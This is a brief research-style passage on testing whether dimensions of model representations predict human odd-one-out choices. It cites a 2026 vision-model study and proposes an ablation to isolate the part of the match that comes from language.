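These tests would probably give different answers for different dimensions, so a single similarity score wouldn't be enough. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) describes each vision model with 50 dimensions, sets 25 of them to zero, and tests how well the other 25 predict millions of human odd-one-out choices. Researchers could do the same with a language model, removing the dimensions that also appear in networks trained without text or labels. If the remaining dimensions still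 predicted people's choices, human language would be the only known source of that part of the match.
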